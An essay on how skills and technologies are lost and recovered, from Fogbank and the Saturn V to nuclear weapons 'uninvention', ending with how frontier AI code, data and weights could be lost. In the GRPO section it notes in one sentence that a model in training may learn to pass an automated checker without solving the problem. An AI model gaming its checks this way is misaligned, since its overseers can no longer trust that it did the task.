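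At Benkard's rate, a factory that stops production keeps 96% of its experience each month, so after five years it would have about 9% left. Thompson's range gives between 2 and 9%. At the rate that Argote and her colleagues found, the factory would keep about 0.000003%, or almost nothing.

If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, a factory that loses 91% of its experience needs about 2.2 times as much labour per plane. That is expensive, but the factory can still build the plane. With the fastest rate of forgetting, the same calculation gives an absurd answer of about 260 times as much labour. A yard can hardly do worse than a complete beginner, and on that learning curve its first ship takes only 4.4 times as much labour as its hundredth. So a rate estimated from busy wartime yards cannot hold over a long shutdown. Some knowledge probably fades within months, while drawings, machines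 and a few experienced workers last much longer.

The older cases fit this account better than they fit a single rate of forgetting. By Benkard's formula, Y-12 should have kept almost none of its experience with Fogbank, yet it relearned the process from old records in about two years. Rocketdyne also expected that restarting production of the F-1 engine would cost far less than developing it had.

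Organisational forgetting is therefore a good measure of how quickly a producer loses efficiency, but it is a poor guide to when the producer will lose the ability altogether. It gives no warning that the last person who understands a step is about to retire, because one retirement may barely change the hours per plane until something goes wrong.

The formula also understates the value of small orders. At Benkard's rate, a factory that runs at a tenth of its normal output for five years ends up with about 18% of its experience, compared with 9% if it stops production. It then needs about 1.7 times the original labour instead of 2.2. That saving alone might not seem worth five years of wages, but the factory also still has people who built the product last month and can teach new recruits.

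## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The know-how for making Fogbank at Y-12 and the finest muslin in Dhaka was lost unintentionally. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologists who coined the word "uninvention", asked whether people could also lose know-how on purpose, a question that also bears on proposals to halt AI. They studied nuclear weapons, which most experts thought could not be uninvented. A group of prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of the bomb to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

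### The argument

MacKenzie published a version of the argument the following year as a chapter in *Knowing Machines*. The argument starts from the claim that textbook physics is not enough to design and build a nuclear weapon. The work also takes tacit knowledge, which designers and production workers pass on in person. If all such work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with this knowledge would die without having trained anyone. Governments might still have drawings, reports and even old weapons, but nobody could make a new weapon by working from these alone. A country that wanted one would have to reinvent it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier than inventing it the first time.

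Few people dispute that skills die out when nobody practises them. Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on how much of the work of building them needs such skills, and on how hard those skills would be to relearn.

The wartime project showed that knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial. Some of the missing knowledge may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi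 concede this and add that historians had not studied the question closely.

### Copying the American bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy a working bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had a team developing its own bomb but decided that a copy would be safer.

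The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton requested 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The size of the effort supports him, although he had an obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution, and the stolen papers did let his team pursue fewer approaches at once. The scientists also knew little about manufacturing, so an experienced mechanical engineer had to take charge of it.

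Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped to write a manual from memory. Fuchs remembered the most because of his spying. Even so, the British team could list the parts of the bomb but did not always know how to make them. It also changed the design for safety reasons, so it had to work out for itself whether the new version would explode. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

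MacKenzie and Spinardi compare these programmes with others:

| Country | Work began | First test | Tried to copy an earlier design | Had people from an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The dates only partly support the idea that each country had to reinvent the bomb. Every later programme took longer than the first, which fits the idea. But Britain, which had both a design and experienced people, took as long as France, which had neither, and longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. If a lack of tacit knowledge had set the pace, Britain should have been the fastest of the four.

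Other things clearly mattered more. Each country had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. Britain had less to spend on this than the superpowers, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can work out from these dates how long the design work alone would take. The teams' own accounts of their problems are better evidence, and they mostly describe practical difficulties in making things.

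Later cases are similar, though secrecy makes them harder to check. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a detailed design that had worked in a test, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much specialised equipment before the 1991 Gulf War and had a large trained workforce, but it had not completed a practical design when the war ended its programme. One assessment blamed the failure on a lack of skilled people.

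The founding of a second American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 was a similar experiment. The new staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories got on badly and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon before. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left its test tower standing. The failures could reflect a lack of tacit knowledge, but Livermore had also deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying something new. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, usually without much personal help from an earlier programme, so a determined team can evidently acquire the missing skills through its own experiments.

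The history therefore shows that building a bomb from someone else's documents is slow and laborious, but not that the attempt is likely to fail. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower and more expensive.

### A few dozen designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By then the designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted the programs could not replace judgment. An experienced designer knew which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. One had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but found he couldn't.

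The interviewees thought that a new designer, even one with the right background in physics, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty in about 1976. Another estimated about seventy for the late 1980s. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War, which is below the first interviewee's peak of eighty. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were no more than a few dozen and that retirements were quickly reducing the number.

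Production depended on experience too. One source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi said that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a weapon could be replicated, and that workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. Another said that when a plant remade an old weapon, batches of material could vary, suppliers could have closed, different people could be doing the work, and new safety rules could forbid the old processes. This was a good forecast of the trouble with Fogbank, made several years before anyone tried to produce it again.

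The testimony of these designers is fairly convincing, although many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to exaggerate how much they depended on experience. The minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to say that their programs were good enough. It is less clear that larger, cruder weapons require such judgment, because most of the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated modern designs with little margin for error.

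### What would survive

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in their newspaper article that textbook knowledge of the physics would last unless there was a social catastrophe. They also gave three reasons why reinventing the bomb might be easier than inventing it had been.

Anyone starting again would know that nuclear weapons could be built. Without that knowledge, the wartime Manhattan Project had to explore several approaches in case some failed, and the American, British and Soviet governments all had to decide how much to gamble on an unproven idea.

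People in other industries also have many of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons. Engineers who run nuclear power stations know how to handle nuclear materials, and people outside the weapons laboratories work with explosives and precision electronics. The wartime project also drew on skills from other fields. Dennis points out that a great many American physicists of the 1930s had been amateur radio enthusiasts and already knew how to solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams. A disarmed country would presumably keep most of its ordinary industry, and with it many people who could learn the rest.

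Finally, every well-documented programme aimed for a sophisticated arsenal. A government or terrorist group that wanted only a crude device, and already had the nuclear material, might need much less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that it would succeed fairly quickly. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building a crude device would be alarmingly easy. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed the need for experienced people from several fields.

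These concessions leave a much weaker claim than "uninvention" suggests, though one that is much easier to defend. In the book chapter, MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lost tacit knowledge as a kind of friction, which would slow down a country that tried to rearm and give others more time to notice. Governments would still have to control nuclear materials and stop wanting the weapons.

### Three newcomers with a library

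Livermore had already run an experiment that bears on how much a designer needs to be taught. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the Nth Country Experiment, which began in spring 1964. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, because a member's facial expression might have given something away. This rule blocked the kind of personal contact that Collins's laser builders had relied on.

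After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem.

The design was probably credible but not dependable, and whether it would have worked is less certain than people often assume. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) highlights a critique in the original report by two other scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. Their better computer programs gave different results, and they thought the newcomers had no good grounds for confidence in the size of the explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that nothing in the report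 implies that anyone except the newcomers expected the design to perform as planned. Censors have removed most of the report's technical content, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

Even on that cautious reading, the experiment counts against the claim that a designer needs five or ten years beside an expert, because Dobson and Selden made a lot of progress without any. Frank warned that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But most governments that wanted a bomb could find a few people that good.

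A paper design leaves out most of what delayed the Soviet and British teams. Dobson and Selden did not have to cast or machine parts, train a workforce, or deal with a machinist who read a drawing differently than they did. They assumed that their imaginary country had suitable factories, and would spend about $60 million on plants to produce the nuclear material and employ several hundred people to run them. Frank told audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

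Their society had not forgotten anything either. They could read two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics, and they had trained at universities where nuclear physics was thriving. Some of the people who teach the subject might not live through a period of disarmament, even though the books would survive it.

### When the testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the nuclear powers might forget a good deal by accident, even if they did not disarm. They pointed to a small precedent, the three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958. During the pause, designers came to rely more on their computer programs. One recalled that young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on some of their weapons.

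The country stopped testing again in 1992, this time for much longer. To make up for the tests, the government paid for stockpile stewardship, a large programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments meant to show whether old warheads still worked. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke studied this programme in 2012 and, according to Ritchie (2023) in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, called it a "repair" of the whole system. The government rebuilt the laboratories' equipment, and designers came to rely on simulations instead of explosions to learn about weapons. On this view, knowledge about weapons survived the end of testing in a different form because people saw the danger of losing it and spent heavily to prevent that.

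A nuclear weapons programme includes far more than a few dozen designers. Geoffrey Steeves, of the US Air Force, counted 15 specialties needed to carry out one underground test, from drilling to nuclear chemistry. Because knowledge is spread over so many groups, a single retirement is less likely to end the programme, but losing any one group can stop the work.

Simulation did not preserve the ability to conduct nuclear tests. In 1993 the Clinton administration ordered the laboratories to stay ready to conduct a test within two to three years. Staff held exercises and kept a list of retirees they could call back. But a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had long since dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos,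 who said the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

The Department of Energy was more optimistic in 2017, saying it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it could waive some of the usual rules. Both may be right, because setting off an existing weapon underground is much easier than measuring what happens inside the explosion, which is what designers most want to know.

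Ritchie uses this history to widen the uninvention argument. He treats a nuclear weapons programme as a system that links materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The system starts to break down unless people keep paying for it, recruiting for it and believing in it. Drawing on research into how technologies decline, he distinguishes two stages. In "weak" decline, production has stopped but the people, equipment and organisations remain, so a government can reverse its decision fairly easily. In "strong" decline, those are gone too, and resuming production would be closer to reinvention than to a restart.

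Several parts of the American nuclear weapons program weakened together in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, closed because of safety and environmental problems. One official estimated that replacing the capabilities of Rocky Flats and similar sites would take at least 12 years. Congress was alarmed enough to set up a commission on how to keep the expertise.

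Ritchie infers that a country which disarmed could not easily stay ready to rearm for decades. The testing example supports him well, because officials were trying to stay ready and still fell behind. Officials in a country that had renounced the weapons would presumably try less hard. But a government that still wants a capability can do a lot to preserve it, as the United States did in the 1990s when it stopped most of the decline before it went too far. Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever it took, would probably manage it, so he thinks disarmament can be made harder to reverse but never completely irreversible.

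### How Los Alamos tries to remember

Los Alamos now treats preserving knowledge as a job in itself, and it devoted an issue of its magazine to the subject (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). One division looks after the classified library and the data from past experiments. The library contains millions of documents, including production records from Rocky Flats, which the division's head says describe every process in detail.

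Such a collection is hard to search. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents. The laboratory has therefore built an AI tool called Terrier, which lets researchers ask a chatbot questions and directs them to relevant documents. It recently went into use and covers more than two million documents. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how their ideas were connected, which was slow. Now language models pick out the important terms in the documents, and the experts check the results.

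The new method is faster, but it can find only what somebody wrote down, so it would be a pity if the laboratory gave up the interviews.

The laboratory also tries to pass on knowledge in person, through mentoring and practice. It employed about 2,400 students in fiscal year 2025. In September 2025 its scientists used a proton beam to film a plutonium sample under extreme conditions, the first such experiment at that facility since 2007. Another team recently completed a test with a harmless substitute for plutonium, after eight years of setbacks. Both were probably triumphs of persistence, as the magazine presents them, but a scientist who completes one large experiment in eight years gets much less practice than the designers of the 1960s did.

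### Has anyone forgotten on purpose?

No established nuclear power has disarmed, so nobody has observed what such a country would forget. The Soviet and British programmes show how hard it is to learn to make a bomb for the first time, but a country that once had an arsenal would start with better records, old equipment and perhaps some elderly experts. Skills did decay in the cases of Fogbank and the Nevada test site, but in both the government wanted to keep or recover the ability. The claim that a country could deliberately forget how to make nuclear weapons is therefore untested, though some good evidence about how skills are passed on supports it.

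South Africa comes closest to a real case. It secretly built a small nuclear arsenal, gave it up, and admitted in 1993 that the weapons had existed. It has not tried to build them again, so nobody knows how much of the skill is left. Little more than thirty years have passed, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were thinking of two generations, so some of the people who worked on the programme could still be alive to advise a new one.

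## What the losses had in common

Many of the older losses are complete, so we can compare them, but South Africa gave up its bomb too recently for anyone to say what it has forgotten. Six conditions recur among the older cases: only a few people could do the work; some of their process knowledge was unrecorded; the customers went away; an essential material or tool came from a single source; the people who knew the method kept it secret; and no outside group could teach it when somebody wanted the ability back.

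The table describes the situation around the time each ability was lost. "Few practitioners" means a single plant or a small community, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. Other readers might judge several entries differently.

| Case | Few practitioners | Unrecorded process knowledge | Vanished demand | Single source | Secrecy | No outside group | Regained? | How long | Cost |
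|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 years from the decision to restart | $69m over budget, plus a new plant |
| Saturn V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, replaced | Over 50 years | Over $55bn, with capsule and ground systems |
| Avcoat | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Up to 10 years | Unknown |
| Carbon phenolic from rayon | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No, replaced | 5 years to develop the replacement | Unknown |
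| Greek fire | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly | About 800 years | Unknown |
| Patterned Damascus blades | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 90 years for simpler patterns, 250 for close copies | Unknown |
| Roman concrete | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Over 1,000 years | Unknown |
| Finest Dhaka muslin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Over 150 years so far | Unknown |
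| Tasmanian bone tools | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | Yes | No | – | – |
| US underground nuclear tests | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not attempted | Estimates start at 6 months | Unknown |

### Which conditions mattered most

No condition is a definite "yes" in every row. Unrecorded process knowledge and the lack of an outside group come closest, since each applies at least partly in nine of the ten cases. These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If Polanyi was right, almost every skill includes something that its practitioners never wrote down, and most of those skills are in no danger. The lack of an outside group is almost part of the definition of a loss, since nobody would call Greek fire lost if a workshop in another country had gone on making it.

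Loss of demand is more informative. The customers clearly went away in seven cases, and nobody knows whether they did in the other three. In the modern cases, demand usually disappeared first. When the orders for Fogbank and the Saturn V ended, the staff, tools and suppliers were still there, but they disappeared over the following years because nobody was paying to keep them.

When only a few people know a method, a coup or a wave of retirements can end it quickly, even if customers still want the product. Some secret methods still last a long time, as Greek fire did. Know-how has also been lost when it was neither secret nor limited to a few people. Many companies built the Saturn V, many people around Dhaka worked on muslin, and every Roman builder could learn the recipe for concrete.

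A single source is different because losing it, as with the rayon for carbon phenolic, can stop production without anybody forgetting anything.

Most of the losses followed one of two patterns. With Fogbank, the Saturn V and Avcoat, demand vanished while important details were still mainly in the workers' heads. Greek fire, and perhaps the Damascus blades, depended on small, secretive groups, so trouble in one place could end production everywhere. The sea, rather than secrecy, cut the Tasmanians off from anyone who could have taught them.

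### Losing an ability and failing to get it back

A practice often ends for one reason and is hard to revive for another. Roman concrete and Dhaka muslin both lost their customers, but the basic recipe for the concrete survived in a book, while reviving muslin also required a cotton plant that had vanished and a spinning skill that nobody had inherited.

Fogbank was lost because the orders ended, but an unrecorded impurity held up the restart. GAO found that NNSA lacked "the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make the material, and a new building provided only the facilities. Secrecy also does much of its damage during a restart, because it leaves no outsiders to relearn from.

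The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how hard each recovery was. Recovering Roman concrete took over a thousand years mainly because few people were trying, while NNSA urgently wanted Fogbank and still needed eight years. The costs are even less useful, because only two rows have a public figure and NASA spent the larger sum on a different rocket.

Rocketdyne estimated in 1992 that restarting production of the F-1 engine would cost $315 million. The Space Review reports that $100 million of this, nearly a third, was for four test engines and a spare, which would have been used to find out whether the revived design worked.

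### An engine, a shrine and instant film

If these conditions matter, abilities that survived or came back easily should not have met all of them. Rocketdyne's engines for the Delta rocket are a good test. The company stopped making them in 1968 and restarted the line in 1989, a gap nearly twice as long as the one between the last production of Fogbank and the decision to make more. A long break in orders is evidently not enough to destroy an ability.

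The most likely explanation is that Rocketdyne was making the Space Shuttle's main engines during those years, so it still employed people who could weld, assemble and test a large rocket engine. By contrast, almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had left. But the evidence about the Delta engine is thin. Rocketdyne itself cited the restart as a reason to believe it could revive the F-1, and The Space Review's account does not include the cost or any problems.

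At the Ise shrine in central Japan, demand for traditional crafts returns on a schedule. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, carpenters first rebuilt the shrine in 690, and the rule is to rebuild it every twenty years with new materials. The current rebuilding will take about nine years and cost $390 million, The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* reports. Craftsmen will also remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects. Ten carpenters' studios are permanently based at the shrine, and growers spend about eight years raising extra-long reeds for the thatch.

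Visit Mie's *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* gives several theories about the purpose of the cycle. A common one is that it passes on carpentry. Another is that twenty years was the legal storage limit for the rice that paid for the work. The shrine's own website, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *This Japanese Shrine Has Been Torn Down And Rebuilt Every 20 Years* (2013), says that the rebuilding preserves traditional technologies. It can have that effect whatever the original reason was.

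Civil war interrupted the rebuilding after 1462, though, and it did not resume until 1585, when nobody who had worked on the previous shrine could still have been alive. Inoue, in *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi*, writes that the carpenters "had no exact memory" of the old buildings and reconstructed them "without precision". He argues that historians should stop using Ise as a model of prehistoric architecture, and he does not list what changed during the gap. Still, his account is very plausible. Japan had plenty of carpenters in 1585, so the knowledge they had lost was the detail of one particular building. Inoue suggests that historians look instead at the Philippines and Sulawesi, where people still build in a related style, so he is in effect proposing an outside group to relearn from.

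Instant film had a much shorter gap. Polaroid closed its last film factory, in Enschede, the Netherlands, in 2008. At the closing event, Florian Kaps, who sold Polaroid products online, met André Bosman, who was managing the factory's dismantling, and they decided to save the plant. Technologist's *The Impossible Project* puts the price of the lease and the machines at €180,000. They hired ten former Polaroid employees and announced a new film after 17 months, according to Cut Out + Keep's *Impossible Project*.

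The team had experts, machines and eager customers, but restarting production was still hard. Hagley's *Impossible Project* (2016) explains that Polaroid had run its own chemical plants, which closed before the film factory did. EMULSIVE's *Squaring the circle* adds that the purchase did not include Polaroid's intellectual property. The team had to develop more than 30 new components, so the work was closer to reinvention than a restart. Bosman, who was selling the new film, said it was clearer and crisper than the original, according to Michigan Public's *Click! Polaroid Snaps Back On The Scene* (2010). But Technologist reported that a picture took more than an hour to appear and that the quality was unreliable.

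The people behind the project later took over Polaroid itself. The company now has the original recipe but still cannot make the original film. Digital Camera World's *Polaroid factory tour reveals the “insanely complex” process behind instant film* gives two reasons: some of the chemicals had been custom-made for Polaroid, and the old methods were worse for the environment. Andrew Billen, who runs film manufacturing, admits the new film is not as good as the old. Nearly 140 people now work at the factory, according to PetaPixel's *A Look Inside Polaroid’s Only Film Factory on Earth* (2025), and one of them started in the 1970s. They have to refurbish parts for machines that nobody makes any more.

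Production could restart quickly because the staff and machines had survived, but the original film could not be reproduced exactly without the lost chemicals. Fujifilm made its own instant cameras and film throughout, so anyone who just wanted an instant photograph had an alternative.

### Does any technology die out completely?

Kevin Kelly's claim that no species of technology has ever gone globally extinct seems to contradict much of the table. He is more cautious in his 2010 book, *What Technology Wants*, where he writes that a close look at a supposedly extinct technology "almost always" turns up somebody who still makes it (quoted in NPR's *Tools Never Die Waddaya Mean Never*, 2011). The journalist Robert Krulwich thought he could find a counter-example in half an hour. He tried carbon paper, engine parts for steam cars, Palaeolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895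 mail-order catalogue, and found that people were still making all of them.

Krulwich then asked NPR's audience for help and chose the three most promising suggestions, which were the Roman corvus (a spiked bridge that sailors dropped onto enemy ships), the ferrite memory cores in early computers and jukeboxes, and radium suppositories. In *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*, Kelly offers gangplanks, ferrite cores made for other uses, and modern devices for rectal radiation therapy as surviving versions. He concedes that this may be "a game of semantics", but Krulwich declared himself beaten.

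Krulwich probably gave up too easily, since a gangplank is not a corvus. But winning that point would have proved little about lost know-how, because a good carpenter could build a corvus if anybody wanted one.

Kelly's "almost always" is probably right about the whole world at any one moment, but the bet didn't account for periods when a technology was lost before being recovered. By 2011 Kelly could have counted both Fogbank and the patterned Damascus blades as survivors, although the ability to make each had been lost for years or generations.

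### Why the pattern is only a guide

The cases in the table have a serious selection bias, because people wrote about them after something had gone wrong. A fair test would also include products that met most of the six conditions but went back into production without trouble. There may be thousands of these, since auditors and historians rarely write about a factory that restarts an old product on time. If they are common, the conditions are much weaker warnings than the table suggests. Ise has the opposite bias, since it is famous for having lasted. The Harvard art historian Yukio Lippit told The Independent that many other shrines were once rebuilt regularly but no longer are.

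Skills that everyone has forgotten are missing from any list of losses. Krulwich's listeners could suggest only things they had heard of. Archaeologists can notice that bone tools disappear from a site, but they are unlikely to notice the loss of a knot or a way of preparing food that left no remains. The true number of losses must therefore be higher than any count of them.

Nobody knows the base rate, the share of all techniques that people eventually lose. To estimate it, a researcher would have to list the techniques in use at some date without knowing what became of them, and then trace each one. Krulwich's catalogue is a crude version of such a list, because the shop chose the tools in 1895 to sell to farmers, before anyone knew which would survive. Every tool on his six pages did. But ordinary farm tools probably met very few of the six conditions, so their survival is weak evidence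 about techniques for making rocket engines or warhead materials.

The six conditions can therefore help identify a vulnerable technology, but they cannot give the probability of losing it. Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because one missing material can stop production, while a secret can last for centuries. With those limits, anyone can ask the same questions of any technology:

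1. How many people can do the work now, and how many separate organisations employ them?
2. Could competent strangers do it from the records alone, and has anybody tried?
3. If the main customers stopped paying, who would keep practising?
4. Which materials or tools come from only one place, and how long would it take to make them somewhere else?
5. Does secrecy keep the method from people who might otherwise preserve it?
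6. If the current producers stopped, who else could teach the method, and would they be willing to?

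## AI ideas, code, data and weights

Ideas, code, data and weights are four of the six layers of frontier AI, and people can copy all four as text or computer files. Copies can help this knowledge survive the deaths and plant closures that ended older crafts, but only if someone outside the original organisation has a copy and knows how to use it.

Each layer has public and private versions, which face very different risks. The table applies the six conditions from the older losses to both. For the private versions, "few practitioners" means the staff of one company. The rows for private versions are partly guesswork, because outsiders can't see what a company has written down.

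| Layer | Few practitioners | Unrecorded process knowledge | Vanished demand | Single source | Secrecy | No outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Withheld ideas | Yes | ? | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Public code | No | Partly | Old versions | No | No | No |
| Private code | Yes | ? | Old versions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Public data | No | Partly | Old versions | Partly | No | No |
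| Private data | Yes | ? | Old versions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Open weights | No | Yes | Old versions | No | No | No |
| Closed weights | Yes | Yes | Old versions | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Demand for AI as a whole is strong. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a copyright case, reports that over a billion people use its models. But demand for any particular version fades within a few years, once a better one comes out. The company then has little reason to keep the old dataset, program or model in working order.

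### Ideas, published and withheld

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, its design and a breakdown of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. Other leading American companies have become similarly secretive about their best models, while some Chinese companies, notably DeepSeek, have kept publishing.

A published idea can be very short. In 2024 DeepSeek described GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method for training a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

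score = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A program then adjusts the weights to make the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

Anyone can copy the formula, but using it well takes judgment. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Engineers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They also have to notice when the model has found a way to pass the checker without solving the problem.

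Outsiders have reconstructed some important methods that companies withheld. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, may have taken only a tenth as much computing to train as o1, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is speculative.

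These cases are good evidence that secrecy alone won't destroy an idea while rivals are working hard on the same problem. But they are a biased sample, because outsiders don't know about the withheld methods that nobody has reconstructed. The rivals could also study the finished product, and they knew that it could be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted that knowledge as an advantage for anyone reinventing nuclear weapons. People rebuilding AI after a long break would still know it was possible, but might have no working model to study.

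Knowing an idea doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can read everything their rivals publish, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They use some of these experiments to look for new ideas, and presumably use others to test which known ideas work. Laboratories seldom publish their failures, so if their internal records disappeared, their successors would have to repeat many of the failed experiments.

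### Code that stops running

Public code covers the main stages of building and using a language model. Programmers can train one with PyTorch, split the work across many chips with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and run the trained model with vLLM. Copies of all three exist on many computers around the world.

Old code usually stops working because the software around it changes. In February 2019, OpenAI published its code for running GPT-2, which relied on Google's TensorFlow library. That September, Google released a new version of TensorFlow without a component the code used, so the code didn't work with it. People could still install the old version, but it needed an old release of the programming language Python that stopped receiving security fixes in 2021. Nvidia's 2020 chips also required newer supporting software than the old TensorFlow had been built for.

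Nobody lost the ability to make GPT-2, because programmers understood it well enough to rewrite it. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a new program and used it to train a model of the same size. Training took 24 hours on one server with eight chips and cost $672. He used different data, because OpenAI had never released GPT-2's training set. Reinventing GPT-2 still required someone who knew what the old code was meant to do.

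A leading company's private code would be harder to revive. It has to keep many thousands of chips working together for weeks, and engineers tune it to the chips, network and storage in their own data centres. Outsiders who had the files would have to replace any internal services the code depends on, much as a manufacturer with perfect drawings of the Saturn V would first have to build the tools to make it. They would probably do better to start with the public programs and search the private code for useful tricks.

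### The two book collections that OpenAI deleted

Datasets are easier to lose than papers. A paper is small, and its authors want people to read it. But OpenAI says training a useful model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. At about six bytes a word, ten trillion words take up 60 terabytes. A company can easily store that much, but few outsiders would keep a spare copy, and copyright law may stop the company from giving them one.

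OpenAI's own records show that it deleted two datasets it had used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It made the datasets, Books1 and Books2, from pirated books that an employee downloaded in 2018 from the website Library Genesis. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the datasets' names and sizes but did not list the books in them. OpenAI stopped training on the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022.

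Authors sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the data. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyer replied that the company had not yet found any copies, according to a letter quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright cases. The lawyer added that OpenAI was gathering information about the datasets' contents so that it could offer a substitute if necessary.

OpenAI eventually recovered them. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had found the versions used for GPT-3 and that GPT-3.5 had used a subset of the same data. The judge notes in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) that the authors dispute that the recovery was complete. One employee's original download also seems to be missing. OpenAI believes that either he did not keep it or nobody moved it when the company changed storage systems.

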